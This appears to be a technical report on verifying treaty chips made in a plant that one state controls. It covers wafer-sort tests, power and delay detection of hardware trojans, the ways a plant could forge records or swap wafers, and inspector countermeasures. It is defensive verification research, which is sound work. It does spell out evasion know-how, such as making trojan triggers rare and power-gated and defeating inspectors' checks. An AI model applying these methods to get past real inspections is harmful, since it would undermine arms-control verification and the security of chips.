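The two states could avoid the problem by banning rework on verification chips. If the process has 30 exposures and one exposure in a hundred fails, about 26% of wafers will fail at least once. The plant would have to start about 540 wafers to finish 400, which seems affordable on an older process. Inspectors would have to watch the plant destroy the rejects, because otherwise the plant could alter them and slip them back into production.

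### Ranking the steps

The steps below are ranked from most to least able to carry a targeted change. The ranking of the first three follows from what their tools can draw, but the order of the rest is a judgement and would depend on the chip's design.

| Rank | Step | Targeted change it could carry | Chips it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposure through a mask, including rework | Any shape in a layer, from doping to wiring | Every chip in the order |
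| 2 | Electron-beam writing | The same, with a different choice for each chip | Every chip, if the added patches are small |
| 3 | Ion-beam editing | A few cut wires, new connections or disabled transistors | Roughly 2,000 a year per machine |
| 4 | Growing the gate insulator and depositing metal | Early wear, worst in the parts that work hardest | Whole wafers |
| 5 | Etching and polishing | Damage to wires that are already narrow or in crowded areas | Whole wafers |
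| 6 | Implantation and annealing, with the approved pattern | Failure of circuits with little margin | Whole wafers |
| 7 | Stripping and cleaning | Almost none | Whole wafers |

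## Wafer sort and electrical measurements

Electrical measurements on the finished wafer are the best way to catch a changed furnace or implanter setting. They are much less reliable for catching a trojan that involves only a few transistors. The plant normally runs these tests itself, so it can falsify the results.

### Process control monitors

Most process control monitors sit in the scribe lines, the narrow lanes that a saw later destroys when it separates the dies. They include single transistors, long resistors, chains of vias and ring oscillators, which are loops of inverters that switch back and forth faster when their transistors are faster. The plant probes them with needles at a few sites on each wafer and records values such as threshold voltage, leakage and resistance. If the plant slowed every transistor by 12% to make one slow path fail, the ring oscillators would slow down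 by a similar amount, and inspectors who knew the normal range would notice.

The monitors contain none of the chip's own circuits, so a trojan in those circuits leaves them unchanged. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) adds that the monitors are few and track only rough differences between chips, not how each type of gate and metal layer behaves. A malicious plant also knows where the monitors are, so it could use a mask that exposes the dies and covers the scribe lines, although this would take an extra exposure that inspectors might count. The two states can make this harder by scattering more monitors among the chip's logic. Those monitors also stay on the chip after the wafer is cut, so inspectors can measure them again later.

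### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

At wafer sort, the needles are mounted on a circuit board called a probe card and arranged to match the die's contact pads. The tester first checks for short circuits and excess leakage, then sends in patterns of 0s and 1s and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Most digital chips have a test mode that links their flip-flops into long chains, through which the tester can load any pattern, run the clock for one or two cycles and read out the result. A wafer map shows the position of every die and whether it is good or bad.

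Software generates the test patterns from the approved netlist to detect likely manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. The trojan's gates are not in that netlist, so the patterns don't target them. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010), in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, conclude that even a test that catches 100% of manufacturing faults guarantees nothing about trojans.

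Random inputs don't depend on the netlist, but they rarely hit a well-chosen trigger. Suppose the trigger needs k particular bits at the same moment, and each test sets those bits at random. One test hits the trigger with a probability of 2^(−k), and the chance that at least one of N tests hits it is

P = 1 − (1 − 2^(−k))^N

When N is much smaller than 2^k, the chance of hitting the trigger is roughly N / 2^k. A normal test program repeats the same inputs on every die, so testing a million dies is no more likely to hit the trigger than testing one. Inspectors could improve the chance by using different inputs on each die.

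| Bits in the trigger | A million tests, same inputs on every die | A million tests on each of a million dies, all different |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | Practically certain |
| 32 | 0.02% | Practically certain |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 million | 60% |
| 64 | 1 in 18 trillion | 1 in 18 million |

Varying the inputs is worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort, but the attacker can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the trigger, which takes a few dozen gates at most. The right-hand column also assumes that every die contains the trojan and that its payload changes something the tester checks. A chip whose payload only leaks a key through the power supply would pass the test.

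Real triggers can be harder to set off than the table suggests, because an attacker can pick wires that are rarely in the required state. If eight independent wires are each in that state 1% of the time, all eight will be in it together in about one of every 10^16 tests, compared with one in 256 for eight random bits. A trigger like A2's, which needs many signal transitions in quick succession, is unlikely to go off in a test mode that runs the clock for only one or two cycles.

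In *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, Pintur (2025) tried random inputs while monitoring power consumption. The power measurements clearly showed when a trojan was active, but random inputs were an impractical way to find the trigger.

### Power and emissions

Even a dormant trojan's gates usually leak a little current, and they slow the wires they tap. To detect these effects, side-channel methods measure a chip's power consumption, delays or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with a golden reference or a model.

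*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposed detecting trojans by measuring power. Inspectors run the same inputs on several chips and record the power each one uses. They take a few of those chips apart to confirm that they are clean, and use the recordings from those few as the reference for the rest. Repeated measurements average out instrument noise, but chips still differ because no two have identical transistors, and these differences can hide a small trojan's current.

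Citing that work, Becker and colleagues write that side-channel methods can typically find trojans no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design, so a trojan in a million-gate chip would need at least 100 to 1,000 gates to be detectable. The figure comes from power simulations, and Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens of millions of transistors would require changes to the design process. A2's trigger draws less than a ten-thousandth of its chip's power, so it falls below the limit.

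Inspectors can detect a trojan more easily by measuring the current at each power pad separately, because the trojan accounts for a larger share of the current in its own region than of the chip's total. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe simulations with nine power connections, in which calibrating each connection with a test pulse made altered chips easier to tell from clean ones. Wafer sort suits this method because the needles touch the pads directly, whereas a package often joins many power pads together.

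An attacker can also switch the trojan off. For *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan (2014) had 18 clean chips and 18 altered ones manufactured. The clean design generates pseudo-random numbers in eight 16-bit registers. The trojan adds a ninth, so it is far larger than the trojans earlier methods had detected, but a transistor cuts off its power until the attacker needs it. With the trojan off, the altered chips' power consumption overlapped completely with the clean chips'. With it on, 16 of the 18 altered chips showed a measurable change. To see this change, inspectors would have to compare the same chip's power consumption with the trojan off and on, because in simulation some chips with an active trojan used less power than others with a dormant one.

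Statistical analysis can help detect a trojan when it is active. In *Reconciling the IC test and security dichotomy*, Sinanoglu, Karimi and colleagues (2013) simulated 200 clean and 200 altered copies of a chip that encrypts and broadcasts data. The trojans leak the key through slight changes in the radio signal. All the chips met their specification, and the two groups overlapped on all six power measurements. But the relationships among the six measurements differed in the altered chips, and analyzing those relationships caught all 200 without rejecting any clean chips.

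The best results from manufactured silicon also involve active trojans. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (Wang, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 65 nm encryption chip with a grid of magnetic sensors built into its top two metal layers. The sensors detected and located four trojans within 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten measurements. The smallest trojan had 329 cells, about 1.1% of the chip, and Wang and colleagues say that methods using conventional external probes fail to detect one that small. The plant that makes the chip would also make the sensors, so inspectors would have to check them too. Wang and colleagues point out that the top metal layers are relatively easy to examine, and that a trusted plant could add them instead.

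Work from 2025 and 2026 is promising but leaves the treaty case largely untested. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to distinguish normal operation from activated trojans without a golden reference. The method was tested on four trojans in encryption circuits, but it would miss a trojan that stayed dormant throughout the test. *ChipletQuake* (2025) used a sensor that measures the electrical impedance of the power supply to distinguish a clean encryption circuit from an altered one on a neighbouring die, with 500 recordings of each. Both circuits were loaded into the same programmable chip, which removed the manufacturing differences that inspectors would face.

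Pintur's other experiment is more relevant to dormant trojans because it did not need to activate the trojan. It compared the behaviour of a network of ring oscillators on a 28 nm process with a reference. The method classified every clean and altered device correctly, but the experiment included only one benchmark trojan.

### Where the reference comes from

A golden chip from another country would not solve the problem. *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test for Hardware Trojan and Recycled IC Detection* (Vakil, 2021) explains that foundries' processes differ too much for a chip from one to serve as the reference for another. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) also lists manufacturing variation, ageing and the difficulty of getting representative baselines among the limits of electrical screening.

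Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming how many chips the attacker altered. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a method that tests several randomly chosen dies and treats them as clean if their results all agree, which assumes that the attacker altered only some of the chips. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine, in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, assume that attackers always alter whole production lots. A state-run plant could do either. The method of Agrawal and colleagues is safer because inspectors take the reference chips apart, but any trojan they fail to recognise under the microscope becomes part of the reference.

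### Delay tests

Delay tests can find much smaller trojans, at least in simulation. The tester sends a signal down a chosen path and raises the clock speed until the result arrives too late, which shows how long the signal takes. A trigger slows the wires it taps by adding electrical load, and a payload usually adds a gate. In the 32 nm cell library that Vakil and colleagues used, a simple gate adds 45 picoseconds. They compare the measured delay with the design software's prediction, so they don't need a golden chip.

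The predicted delay is never exact, because the supply voltage dips when many transistors switch, transistors vary from die to die, and the plant keeps improving its process after it has released the models. To correct for these effects, Vakil and colleagues simulate the voltage dips, sort the dies into fast, normal and slow groups, and train a neural network for each group. The network uses 48 properties of a path, such as the number of gates and the length of wire in each metal layer, to estimate how far the measured delay should differ from the predicted one. Averaging a path's delay over many dies then divides the random part of the variation by the square root of the number of dies, so 100 dies cut it to a tenth.

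They flag a path if its delay is still off by more than four times the network's typical error, or 27 to 39 picoseconds for the fast dies. In simulations of three circuits, this flagged 80 to 89% of payloads and only 0.1 to 0.4% of clean paths. It found fewer triggers, because tapping a wire slows it less than an extra gate does. Inspectors who tested 100,000 clean paths would still get 100 to 400 false alarms. Vakil's thesis deals with these by testing other paths through the suspect wire, since a trojan on that wire should delay all of them. The same measurements might reveal a parametric trojan that slows existing gates.

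Averaging works badly if only a few dies contain the trojan. If one die in 30 has the extra gate, the average delay rises by only 1.5 picoseconds. The wafer map shows which dies came from the same position in the exposure field, so inspectors could average each position separately. This should reveal a trojan that the plant had put in one of the mask's copies of the chip, but it would not reveal trojans that an electron-beam writer had scattered across the wafer.

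*LIB-TRAP* (2026) gives reasons for caution about delay tests in general. Manufacturing variation can greatly shift the threshold between clean and altered chips, and there is no fixed reference for comparing simulated delays with those measured on the silicon. Detection methods also assume that the foundry has not falsified its cell library, so the false timing models that Momin and colleagues warn about could defeat them.

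### How the plant could cheat at wafer sort

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar treat manufacturing tests as trusted only if the client runs them in its own test centre. A plant that runs the tester can edit the results. It could report normal leakage for a wafer that leaks too much, or leave out a test that would expose a trojan.

The foundry also decides which dies to throw away. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018) explains that failing chips are discarded and that the foundry itself determines or predicts the yield, the fraction of good chips. Suppose 95% of a million dies work and the foundry reports 90%. It then has 50,000 unreported working verification chips. It could practise attacks on them, alter some with an ion beam, or later substitute them for approved chips. It could also discard the altered dies that gave unusual readings and keep the rest.

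Many plants also program chips at wafer sort. They blow fuses, tiny one-time links that can store an identity number, a sensor's calibration or a setting that disables the debug port. A voltage alarm with the wrong calibration might never go off. If the plant loads the signing key, it can keep a copy and use it to forge records. This doesn't alter the chip, so a microscope would not reveal it. The chip should therefore generate its own key after it leaves the plant, with both states present.

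An open debug port could give an attacker the same power as a trojan. Radical Notion's *CWE-1297*, an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses, warns that chips reach outside test and assembly companies with many debug and test modes still accessible. It recommends keeping as little confidential information as possible on the chip at that stage. Test modes can also speed up ageing. Sinanoglu and colleagues calculated that holding a circuit in two chosen test patterns for two months would slow its longest path by an average of 6.6 or 8.3%, depending on the set of circuits, while four months of random patterns would have almost no effect.

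### If inspectors bring their own tester

Inspectors who use their own tester, probe card and test program don't have to rely on the plant's results. They can choose random inputs on the day, measure power and delay, and try to open the debug port after the plant has blown the fuse that should close it. They should finish any tests that need the port before the plant blows the fuse, because closing the port locks them out too.

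Testing every die is feasible if the test is short. If it takes two seconds and the probe card touches 16 dies at once, a million dies take about 35 hours. Inspectors would also have to check each wafer's identity, because the plant could otherwise submit clean wafers for testing and ship different ones.

The plant would have reason to distrust the inspectors' tester, because a rigged one could damage dies with excess voltage or blow the wrong fuses, and the plant might get the blame for the failures. Both states should be able to examine the equipment and approve the test program beforehand, with only the random inputs kept secret, though these precautions would not make a rare trigger easier to find.

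### Tracing a chip to its plant

Electrical measurements can also help show which plant made a chip. This matters if a state might make altered copies in a second plant and substitute them for the inspected chips. Helinski, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, tested the idea at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They had the same 350 nm chip made at two plants, in one lot at the first and two at the second, and measured 159 working chips. Each contained 512 small test circuits, including resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators. Software trained on these measurements identified the plant with up to 98.7% accuracy.

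The method also distinguished the second plant's two lots with up to 98.8% accuracy. This weakens the first result, because the first plant made only one lot, so the apparent difference between plants may have been an ordinary difference between lots. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be due to chance, since there were only three lots, and may not carry over to newer processes. Even at 98.7% accuracy, the method would misclassify about 13,000 of every million chips if used on individual chips, so it is better suited to checking whole batches.

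A more practical use would be to record a fingerprint of individual dies at wafer sort and measure them again after packaging, in case somebody on the packaging line swaps the die. Helinski and colleagues note that circuits which turn manufacturing variation into a response unique to each chip already allow this kind of comparison. The full set of Sandia measurements took about 13 minutes per chip, so measuring a million chips on one tester would take almost 25 years. Measuring three dies from each of 400 wafers would take 11 days, and a much shorter set of measurements might be enough to recognise a single die.

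### Drawing samples from the finished wafer

Inspectors who control the tests can rule out large changes to the process, wrong fuse settings that they can read or test, and any fault that affects the functions they try. They can't rule out a small dormant trojan or a subtle leak, so they also need to take some chips apart.

The finished wafer is a practical place to choose those chips. The plant has completed every layer, so to tamper with a chip after this point, it would have to edit the chip with an ion beam or swap it for another. Every die still has a wafer number and a position, so inspectors can account for all of them, whereas loose dies are easy to mix up or lose. Inspectors also don't have to remove packaging before examining a die.

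Inspectors should choose die positions at random before anyone runs the tests, and keep those dies in the sample even if they fail. Otherwise the plant could keep an altered die out of the sample by marking it as bad, then package it anyway. Inspectors should also measure the chosen dies thoroughly before taking them apart, so that the measurements from those found clean can serve as the golden reference for the rest of the order.

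## What a resident inspector could observe in an automated cleanroom

A wafer spends weeks or months inside the plant's machines before it is finished and inspectors sample chips from it. In a modern 300 mm plant, an inspector could work a whole shift without seeing a wafer. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry batches of up to 25 wafers from tool to tool in sealed pods. A vehicle lowers the pod onto a shelf at the front of the tool, a robot opens the pod's door from inside the tool, and the wafers go in and out behind closed panels. Wright's *Material handling trends in semiconductor cleanrooms* describes how plants gradually removed people from this work until almost nobody handled a wafer directly.

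Wafers return to the same tools repeatedly over hundreds of steps, rather than moving along a line. Three chips in a Pentagon pilot project took about five months, from the handover of the designs in December 2022 to finished wafers in May 2023. These dates come from *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), which presents the findings of 27 experts under the US Air Force's chief scientist.

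Around 2001, a large plant had 4,000 to 5,000 batches in progress at once, according to Bonora and Feindel's *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization*. The 16 batches needed for a million verification chips would be less than half a percent of that total.

An inspector is more likely to see people in older plants, which use 200 mm wafers. *A Simulation-Based Approach for an Effective AMHS Design* (Ben-Salem, Yugma and colleagues, 2017) describes one owned by the chip maker STMicroelectronics. In its lithography area, the tools loaded wafers automatically, but operators carried the batches of wafers and more than 4,000 masks by hand and stored them on shelves. The plant was about to automate this work with 14 ceiling vehicles for wafers and eight for masks.

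A verification chip made on an older process might come from a plant like this. An inspector there can follow an operator and ask where a box is going, but the operator can swap two boxes behind a shelf without leaving an electronic record. Coleman's panel concluded that production data adds little in plants without automation, and that controls based on watching people add little in highly automated ones. The older plant would therefore need more inspectors on the floor, while the newer, automated plant would need more people who can read its software.

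In either kind of plant, an inspector standing beside a tool can learn almost nothing about the pattern on a wafer. A scanner takes the same time and makes the same movements whether it prints the approved pattern or an altered one. Even a wafer lying in the open looks like a grid of coloured rectangles. If the wafer were enlarged to the length of a football pitch, the trigger of the A2 trojan would measure about 2 millimetres. The inspector can confirm only that a pod arrived, how long it stayed and whether anybody opened the machine.

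### The plant's own records

An automated plant records far more than an inspector could see. Each pod has a radio tag that the tools can read and rewrite, and each wafer has an identity mark. Wright also describes "slot control", in which a tool returns every wafer to the slot it came from, so that the software can always locate each wafer. A malicious owner could falsify any of these records.

| What inspectors check | Who produces the record | How the plant could forge it |
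|---|---|---|
| Pod identity | Tag readers on tools and storage shelves | Copy the tag onto a second pod |
| Wafer identity | Cameras in tools and sorting machines | Engrave the same mark on another wafer |
| Route of each batch | The plant's tracking software | Edit the database, or run a step on a disconnected tool |
| Moves and waiting times | The transport system | Blame a delay on a queue or breakdown |
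| Recipes and tool logs | Each tool's computer | Change the settings but keep the recipe's name, or edit the log |
| Maintenance visits | Work orders and the tool maker's service reports | Invent a fault, or do extra work during a real repair |
| Wafers in and out | Purchasing, scrap and shipping records | Swap wafers one for one, or report good wafers as scrap |

Only the service reports come partly from an outside company. However, the records overlap, which makes forgery harder. An extra exposure takes up time on a scanner, moves a mask and uses resist, and the plant would have to hide all of that consistently. Inspectors can add to the difficulty by demanding a hash of every log each hour. The plant then can't rewrite earlier records after hearing an inspector's question, although it can still write false ones as it goes along.

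Inspectors could also bypass the central database by connecting their own computer to the tools, since modern tools follow data standards that let several computers subscribe to a tool's status. To feed that computer false data, the plant would have to tamper with the software on the tools themselves, which come from several manufacturers.

Coleman's panel names unexpected delays as one sign that somebody may have had an opportunity to tamper with a batch. This sign is hard to use in a busy plant. Bonora and Feindel give the example of a factory with 600 tools. With 4,000 to 5,000 batches in progress, it would have about seven or eight batches per tool, so most of them must be waiting at any moment. An extra exposure takes only minutes, and a ceiling vehicle needs less than half a minute to pick up or put down a pod, so inspectors would have to spot a delay of a few minutes among hours of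 ordinary queuing.

The scanner's log matters most, and it should show which mask the scanner used, on which wafers and how many times. Recipe logs are large but deserve less attention, because most recipes cannot target a few transistors.

### Swapping wafers

The plant could defeat most of these checks without forging anything if it made two sets of wafers. One set would follow the inspected route, with the approved masks and accurate logs. The altered set would go through the same process under another customer's name. The plant would swap the two before shipment, and the wafer count would be correct throughout.

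A state could easily afford this. Bonora and Feindel valued an average batch of 300 mm wafers at $200,000, so 16 batches would be worth $3.2 million, and the altered masks would add to the cost. The extra wafers would be hard to notice among the 100,000 or more already in progress.

A plant could make the exchange wherever wafers change pods. Plants have legitimate reasons to use sorting machines, which add test wafers, split batches and rearrange the wafers within a batch. A plant could also exchange whole pods in a storage area after copying the tag. The agreement can remove most of the excuses for moving wafers by forbidding the plant to split or merge batches of verification chips, or to return a wafer that has left its pod for an unlisted purpose.

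The plant can benefit from replacing the clean wafers with altered ones late in production, because the clean wafers will have passed every earlier check. But it spends less if it replaces them after forming the transistors and before adding the wiring, because it then needs altered masks only for the transistor layers. The altered wafers receive their wiring under full inspection, and the wiring covers the change.

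To detect a swapped wafer, inspectors need a feature that the plant cannot copy. Baker lists unique identifiers among the methods nuclear inspectors already use at declared facilities. An engraved wafer number is too easy to reproduce, but the laser that engraves it melts the silicon slightly differently each time. Inspectors could photograph those irregularities under a microscope. The random texture on the matte back of a 200 mm wafer might also work, but 300 mm wafers are polished on both sides. Both methods would need testing, because furnaces, etching and new films alter these surfaces over hundreds of steps.

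Inspectors should also control the blank wafers. A wafer that looks blank could already contain doped patches, and a plant with its own supply can start as many extra wafers as it likes. If the other state or a neutral supplier delivers the blanks in sealed boxes, inspectors can account for each one. The plant would reasonably want to test some of the blanks before using them, because a contaminated one could spoil its tools.

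### Evidence that inspectors collect themselves

Inspectors could use their own cameras to watch the loading shelves, sorting machines and storage areas. The footage would show which pods were brought together and when somebody opened a tool. Wright explains that newer cleanrooms are single large halls, whereas older ones put the front of each tool in a clean bay and the rest behind a wall. In an older plant, a technician could reach into the back of a machine without appearing on any camera in the bay, so inspectors would need cameras on both sides of the wall.

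Seals on the pods would protect the wafers between tools, but tools have to open the pods constantly. Bonora and Feindel give about 400 steps for a process of the mid-1990s and expected 600 for the next generation. Sixteen batches would therefore require 6,400 to 9,600 openings. If production took two months, somebody would have to break and replace a seal every 9 to 14 minutes, day and night. An electronic seal that recorded the time of each opening would be more practical, and inspectors could compare its record with the tool's log. They would need hand-applied seals only for long waits and for journeys out of camera range.

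Inspectors could use sensors on the tools to check some of the logs. A second pass with another mask would roughly double the number of exposures, which a meter on the scanner's power supply or a light sensor near its source might detect. Inspectors would have to calibrate the meter or sensor during a run they had watched closely, and they would still need custody of the masks to know which one was in the scanner.

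The most informative step would be to take part-processed wafers without warning. An inspector standing at a tool would name a pod and a slot, watch the wafer go into a box, and seal the box for the laboratory. If the inspector instead ordered a pod from a central store, a plant with a duplicate set of untampered wafers could use the delay to send the duplicate. Bonora and Feindel say that such a pod can take 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, and the plant's software selects which pod to send.

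Taking one wafer from each batch would remove 4% of production, so the plant would have to start about 417 wafers to finish 400. At Bonora and Feindel's valuation, each wafer would be worth about $8,000. Inspectors could examine the actual pattern on the removed wafer, which they cannot do from a log, and the plant cannot prepare for their choice of wafer. But that wafer cannot reveal tampering in later steps, and the plant could still exchange the remaining wafers the next day, so inspectors have to keep track of those wafers until the end of production.

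### Comparing measurements with the design

Plants already measure wafers during production, mostly to check that lines have the right width and that layers are aligned. These measurements cover very little of the wafer. If an electron microscope takes 50 images of a wafer after one step, each 10 micrometres square, the images cover about one part in 14 million of its surface. The plant also chooses the locations, which often contain test structures rather than working circuits. Such measurements detect a drifting process well but would find a trojan only by luck.

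In a patent, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Southern California propose extending the measurements to entire layers before comparing them with the layout file. They estimate that an ordinary electron microscope needs about a second for each 10-micrometre square, or 11.5 days for a square centimetre. A machine with 91 parallel beams would be roughly 90 times faster. They would also use one neural network to sharpen coarse images and another to fill in the quarter of the area that the microscope skips. Together, these changes would make imaging 480 times faster than with the ordinary microscope, reducing the time for a square centimetre to about 35 minutes.

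Inspectors should not use either network. If a trojan lay in the skipped quarter, the second network would probably fill that area with an ordinary circuit like those in its training data. The sharpening network could similarly replace a small unfamiliar shape with a familiar one.

The 91-beam machine is fast enough on its own for a simple chip. It could image one layer of a 25-square-millimetre die in about 46 minutes. Imaging one die from each of the 16 batches after each of the 30 exposures would take about 15 days of machine time. Imaging one layer of a whole wafer would take three months, so inspectors would still have to choose dies at random.

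The comparison could also miss a small trojan if it averages over too large an area. One option in the patent is to average the squared difference in brightness over all pixels and raise an alarm above a threshold such as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the trigger of the A2 trojan could shift the average for a whole 25-square-millimetre die by at most 0.0000005. In a 10-micrometre square that contained the entire trigger, it could shift the average by up to 0.13, which exceeds only the lowest threshold. Inspectors would do better to look for local differences in shape. Another option is for a network to list the logic cells it recognises and compare them with the design, but this could miss a change to the wiring.

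Jacob and colleagues expect no additional processing cost, because foundries already share in-line data with customers. That seems true of the usual measurements, but imaging complete dies would add a lot to them. The patent's figures include sharpened microscope pictures and estimated scan times but no detected trojan, so the method remains a proposal. It could help inspectors because it shows each layer before the next one covers it, without destroying the wafer, though ordinary images would still miss a change of dopant.

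### The plant's objections

The plant would object mainly to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Recipes, yields and the choice of tools can all help a competitor. Even the floor plan, which cameras would record, can be sensitive. Ben-Salem and colleagues, who worked with STMicroelectronics, could not publish the layout of the workshop they studied. The two sides could keep the footage in a jointly locked cabinet at the plant, send only hashes outside, and review recordings together when something looked wrong. Tool logs could stay on a jointly locked computer that reported only discrepancies.

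The plant's other customers have not agreed to let a foreign state photograph their products or count their orders, but an altered set of verification chips could move through the plant labeled as one of those orders. Inspectors who are allowed to look only at the declared batches cannot rule this out, but the plant could lose customers if inspectors are allowed to open any pod.

The risk of contamination seems manageable. Since the wafers stay inside pods and tools, the room no longer has to be as clean as it once did, and a properly dressed inspector in the aisle does little harm. Opening a pod is riskier because moisture or oxygen would damage the wafer between some steps, which Wright notes must follow each other quickly or under inert gas. Inspectors could agree in advance on points where a batch can safely wait.

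Lost output could matter more, because a chip plant makes money by keeping expensive tools busy. An inspection that stops a scanner delays every product that needs that scanner. The agreement would have to compensate the owner for these delays, or the owner would have a legitimate commercial reason to resist every inspection.

Baker found that states negotiating nuclear inspections had the same worries about commercial secrets, disruption and cost, but still accepted inspectors close to sensitive sites. However, a nuclear inspector can learn a lot by measuring the amount of material, while a chip inspector has to establish that a very complicated object contains nothing extra.

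### Outside oversight that already exists

The US Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip plants for military work, began in 2004 as a contract with IBM, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, now accredits suppliers at every stage from design and mask making to packaging and testing, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*. In 2023 it accredited GlobalFoundries' advanced plant in Malta, New York, Semiconductor Digest reported.

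*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation from the American defence industry association NDIA, lists what accreditation covers: the security clearance of buildings and staff, quality management, a documented chain of custody, process controls, and internal and external audits. The list includes no requirement to examine the pattern on a wafer.

The agency says that trusted suppliers prevent tampering, but Coleman's panel says that the Trusted Foundry system assumes good commercial practice will protect the chips and does not verify this. The panel adds that nobody can prove that cleared employees have not subverted production. The list of requirements supports the panel's view, because the system mainly protects secrets and relies on people vetted by the American government. Rival states cannot copy this approach. Even friendly foreign plants mostly fail to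 qualify because they would need clearance for secret work, according to NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017).

The programme does show that a commercial plant can operate with outsiders present. Coleman describes independent assessors who work alongside the suppliers and, as an example of a measure for classified chips, cleared staff who oversee wafer and mask handling. A treaty could use the same arrangement with inspectors from both sides.

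American officials also audit plants that supply parts for military and space equipment. *NASA Feedback to DLA Land & Maritime Moratorium on Wafer Fab Audits* (Sampson, 2018) reviews eleven years of these audits, which covered several kinds of chip supplier. Roughly three in ten took place outside the continental United States, so plants abroad do sometimes admit a foreign government's auditors. Thirty audits of suppliers of simple components such as diodes produced an average of 17 findings per audit, most of them minor. But the auditors were checking quality, and the visit to the wafer plant itself could take half a day. Plants that supplied chips to other companies typically went 3.7 years between audits. Some plants also required non-disclosure agreements. In 2017 the responsible agency suspended the wafer-plant audits for six months while it reviewed its workload.

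The closest precedent for using production records as evidence is the pilot project with Intel and GlobalFoundries. Both companies delivered the data that the government requested, nearly all of which they already collected for their own purposes. But the reviewers struggled with inconsistent formats, restrictions on proprietary data and the volume of data, and they had not finished evaluating the manufacturing data when the panel reported. The project tested only the lowest of three levels of assurance. The National Security Agency published its recommended practices for that level in August 2026, as the first of three reports, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

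Coleman's panel rated mask making and wafer fabrication as the least vulnerable stages in a chip's life and advised the Pentagon to spend its money elsewhere. It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter an advanced chip there without detection. That is plausible where the plant's owner is honest and hundreds of engineers would investigate an anomaly. NDIA's 2017 paper argues that tampering with a mask would require collusion to get past inspection, and that a harmful process change would have to leave the monitor data unaffected to escape notice. A state that runs the plant can order the collusion and edit the data, so the panel's rating does not apply to plants inspected under a treaty.

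### A separate production campaign

Many of these difficulties come from mixing the verification chip with other work. DMEA offers dedicated runs at GlobalFoundries, in which a wafer carries only one customer's design, but the same tools still process other customers' wafers. Rival states would need to reserve the tools as well. The plant could clear other work from a group of tools, fence off the area and run all 16 batches as one campaign.

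Only inspected masks and sealed blank wafers would enter the fenced area, and only sealed finished wafers and recorded scrap would leave. Inspectors could then open any pod inside without seeing another customer's product. Queues would be short enough that an unexplained delay would stand out, and the plant would have no legitimate reason to bring in another mask. However, the area would have to contain nearly every type of tool, because wafers return to the same machines dozens of times. Each trip to a furnace elsewhere in the building would need a sealed pod and an escort.

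The main cost would be idle equipment, because the 40 hours of exposures would fill less than 3% of one scanner's time over two months. The Pentagon, which Coleman's panel says cannot afford dedicated plants, needs many kinds of chips made on many processes. Two states that need one simple chip could use old 200 mm tools and make several years' supply in a single campaign. No good estimate of the price exists. The panel heard figures from $200 million to $5 billion for a different task, protecting classified production, and did not find them credible without further analysis.

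The plant's owner could still make a set of altered wafers in another building, but it would then have to get them past a gate that inspectors guard or wait until the chips reached the packaging line.

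## Delayering and imaging finished chips

If the plant alters a chip in another building, or swaps in an altered chip on the packaging line, the finished chip still contains the alteration. Inspectors can find it by opening the chip and photographing its circuits, which destroys the chip.

The best public test of the idea is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They compared four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, with their layout files. A red team created small differences between each chip and its file, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

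### From the chip to a list of alarms

An analyst who starts from the front has to strip every metal layer to reach the standard cells, but from the back only silicon is in the way. The blue team milled most of the silicon off the back with a computer-controlled machine and etched away the rest. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe thinning a smart card's chip in a similar way, until only 1 or 2 micrometres of silicon remained, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. A bare die is not flat, and its curvature changes during polishing, so the machine keeps measuring the surface and adjusting the cut.

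A scanning electron microscope then photographs the exposed cells in small tiles. Smaller tiles show more detail but take longer to cover the die. Vashistha and colleagues timed several settings on a die 1.5 millimetres square, with 2,048 by 2,048 pixels in each tile. At one microsecond per pixel, the whole die took 22.5 minutes with tiles 100 micrometres wide (about 49 nanometres per pixel) and more than nine hours with tiles 20 micrometres wide (about 10 nanometres per pixel). Holding the beam on each pixel of the smaller tiles for 32 microseconds to reduce noise raised the time to about 265 hours. Inspectors can therefore work much faster on chips made with an old process, where the features are large enough to show up in wide tiles.

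In the dataset the team released, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), neighbouring tiles overlap by 10%. Software matches the features in the overlaps and joins the tiles into one large picture. Small errors in the joins add up, and the blue team's pictures came out slightly trapezoid. To make the layout fit, the team had to distort it slightly as well as shift, turn and scale it. It also had to flip the layout, because a picture taken from the back is a mirror image. Once every cell's outline lay over the right spot, software cut the picture into one small image per cell and labelled each with the cell's name in the layout.

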